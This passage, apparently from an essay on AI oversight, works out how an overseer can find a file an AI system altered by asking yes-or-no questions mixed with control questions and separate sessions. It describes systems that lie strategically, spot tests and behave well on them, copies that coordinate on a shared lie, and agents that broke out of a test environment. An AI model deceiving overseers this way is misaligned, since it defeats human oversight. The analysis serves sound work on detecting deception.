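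The number needed is roughly three divided by the rate of lies. It is 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 for tests of harmful behaviour at the 1% rate. Financial auditors use the same arithmetic when they sample a company's records. In McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, finding no errors among 300 records puts the error rate at 1.0% or less, and finding one error raises that limit to 1.6%.

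Whether 59 control questions justify assuming at most two lies depends on the length of the search. At a 5% rate of false answers, the chance of three or more is 5.8% among 18 questions, 21% among 32 and 46% among 50, which is another reason to prefer the 18. If 299 control questions support a rate of 1%, the chance of three or more among 18 is below 0.1%.

A system that lies once in 1,000 answers passes 59 control questions about 94% of the time. If those lies fall at random, they hardly matter, because the chance that three of them land in the same 18-question search is less than one in a million. But a system with the same lie rate can tell three lies in 3,000 answers, all of them in this search, and make it name the wrong file. Unlike an invoice, which can't change once the auditor has picked it, an AI system that recognises the questions that matter can behave well on the rest. The control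 questions therefore work only if the system can't tell them apart from the questions that matter.

If they are, the overseer can drop the assumption of a steady rate and prepare for a system that tells exactly three lies, without knowing which answers count. If the overseer checks each answer with probability c, all three lies go undetected with probability (1 − c)³. Keeping this to 5% requires c to be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. If the system tells more than three lies, the overseer is more likely to catch at least one.

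Checking 63% of the real answers would defeat the purpose, because the overseer would have to establish about eleven of the 18 independently, and ten well-chosen true answers are enough to find the file. The overseer has to add control questions instead. If 30 of them are mixed in with the 18 real questions, the probability that three randomly placed lies all fall on real questions is 816/17,296, or 4.7%. The session then has 48 questions, and the 30 controls provide no information about the file.

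The overseer can reduce the total from 48 questions to 43 by using the 21-question list to correct up to three lies. The system then needs four lies to mislead the overseer, and with more lies it is more likely to lie on a control question. 22 control questions are enough for a 95% chance that it does so at least once.

### Where control questions can come from

In this search, the overseer can't know the true answer to "Is it in this set?" without knowing something about the file. One way to learn something is to inspect some files. If the overseer has inspected 100 files and found them clean, the true answer to "Is it one of these 100?" is "no". But such a question can catch only a false "yes", so a system that protects its secret by falsely answering "no" would pass every time.

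Questions on related subjects have a similar weakness. For their models with a secret about the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age or hair colour. They expected honest answers to the control questions and used them to see whether a lie detector would raise false alarms. The control questions would be a misleading measure of honesty, because 80 correct answers in a row would suggest a lie rate below 3.7% even though the model was trained to lie about the user's gender.

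The remaining option is to stage the whole situation, with a file whose identity the overseer knows, and ask exactly the questions of the real search. This takes more work, but one staged case can provide as much evidence as many easy questions. Kaur measures the worth of a clean result by how much more likely a safe system is to produce it than an unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe system would fail a staged case 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. The overseer would need about 4,400 passes to get the same effect from questions that an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 times and a safer one once in 2,000. A staged case should therefore give the system the same reason to lie as the real search does, and it is useless if the system notices that it is a test.

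Lie detectors can't replace control questions yet. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors fall far short of supporting a claim, with at least 95% confidence, that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. More training data may not fix this. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, a detector trained on 100 transcripts with access to one layer of the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts with access to text alone. Even detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.67 on kinds of lies missing from the training data.

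### One conversation or separate sessions

In one long conversation, the system sees every earlier question and answer. It can keep its answers consistent, count its lies and save them for the questions that decide the search. If the questions are adaptive, it can also see which files the overseer suspects.

Separate sessions without shared memory take this away, but the system must still know in each session which file it altered. If that information is only in the original conversation, a "no" in a new session would be an honest mistake. The overseer can instead copy the conversation just before the questioning and ask one question in each copy. The system then remembers the alteration in every copy but doesn't know what it said in the others.

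Repeating a question is much less useful in this arrangement because identical copies are likely to give the same answer. If they are inclined to lie about one digit, all five answers about it can be false. The 18-question list is a better fit because all its questions are different. In the 12-question method, the overseer can reverse the second check and ask "Is it one of the other 1,023 files?", which also guards against a system that says "yes" or "no" out of habit.

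Separate copies can agree on a lie without communicating. If each one follows the rule "answer as if it were file 1", their answers will be consistent. This takes at least five lies with the 18-question list and at least eight with the 22-question list, but the shared rule makes the extra lies effortless. Kaur makes the related point that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it thinks it is being tested, the trials are no longer independent, so adding more of them provides less evidence than adding independent trials would.

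The benefit of separate sessions therefore depends on where the motive to lie comes from. Cooney and colleagues instructed models to lie about trivia, and checked what each model believed by asking the same questions under a neutral prompt. They kept only the questions that the model then answered correctly. A fresh session can reveal the truth when the reason to lie is in the conversation, but a model trained to lie still has that tendency in every session.

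For most purposes, it is better to question separate copies of the system, with the questions in random order and the control questions spread among them. A single conversation is better when the overseer wants to find out whether the system can keep up a story under pressure.

The overseer should also question the system directly. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who asks the model a different question from the auditor's and passes on the answer. Their detectors could not tell honest reports from manipulated ones by yes-or-no answers alone, no matter how many questions they used. Access to the model's internal activity made detection possible.

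### Fixed list or adaptive questions

For 1,024 files and two lies, adaptive questioning doesn't lower the worst case below the 18 questions a fixed list needs, so the choice depends on other considerations. A fixed list lets the overseer ask all the questions at once, in separate copies of the system. It also makes a consistent set of answers more convincing, because it takes five lies to make all 18 answers fit the wrong file. The 12-question and 32-question methods stop as soon as the two-lie budget allows, so three lies can lead to the wrong file. Adaptive questions are simpler to state, and the overseer can stop sooner when the system is honest. They are also necessary if the overseer fears that a quarter or more of the answers may be false.

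A fixed list of questions has to stay secret until the questioning begins, or the system and its developer can prepare. Outside auditors can't always keep their questions secret. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and a scope of seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Seven yes-or-no answers, even if all true, could distinguish at most 128 files, though the researchers' questions were surely broader than yes or no.

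### When the answers contradict each other

The overseer should decide how to handle contradictory answers before asking the first question, because afterwards it is tempting to explain away any answer that points to an unwelcome file. If some file fits all the answers but one or two, the search has worked as planned and the overseer can name that file. It is still worth rewording the contradicted questions and putting them to new copies. If the answer changes with the wording, a misunderstanding is more likely than a lie, and the overseer can fix the question before using it again.

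The overseer shouldn't let the system learn which of its answers conflicted. If the overseer asks it to explain an inconsistency within the same conversation, the system learns exactly what to repair, and its next answers may be more consistent without being any truer.

If every file contradicts at least three answers, the assumption of at most two lies has failed, and the overseer shouldn't simply name the closest file. With the 22-question list, if the closest file contradicts three answers, every other file contradicts at least five, so the closest one is right unless the system told five or more lies. Whether to accept that depends on why the third lie occurred. If the false answers look like scattered misreadings of long lists, the overseer should use simpler questions and a larger budget. If they all point away from the same file, that suggests the system is protecting it, and a system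 that has told three lies for that purpose may well tell five.
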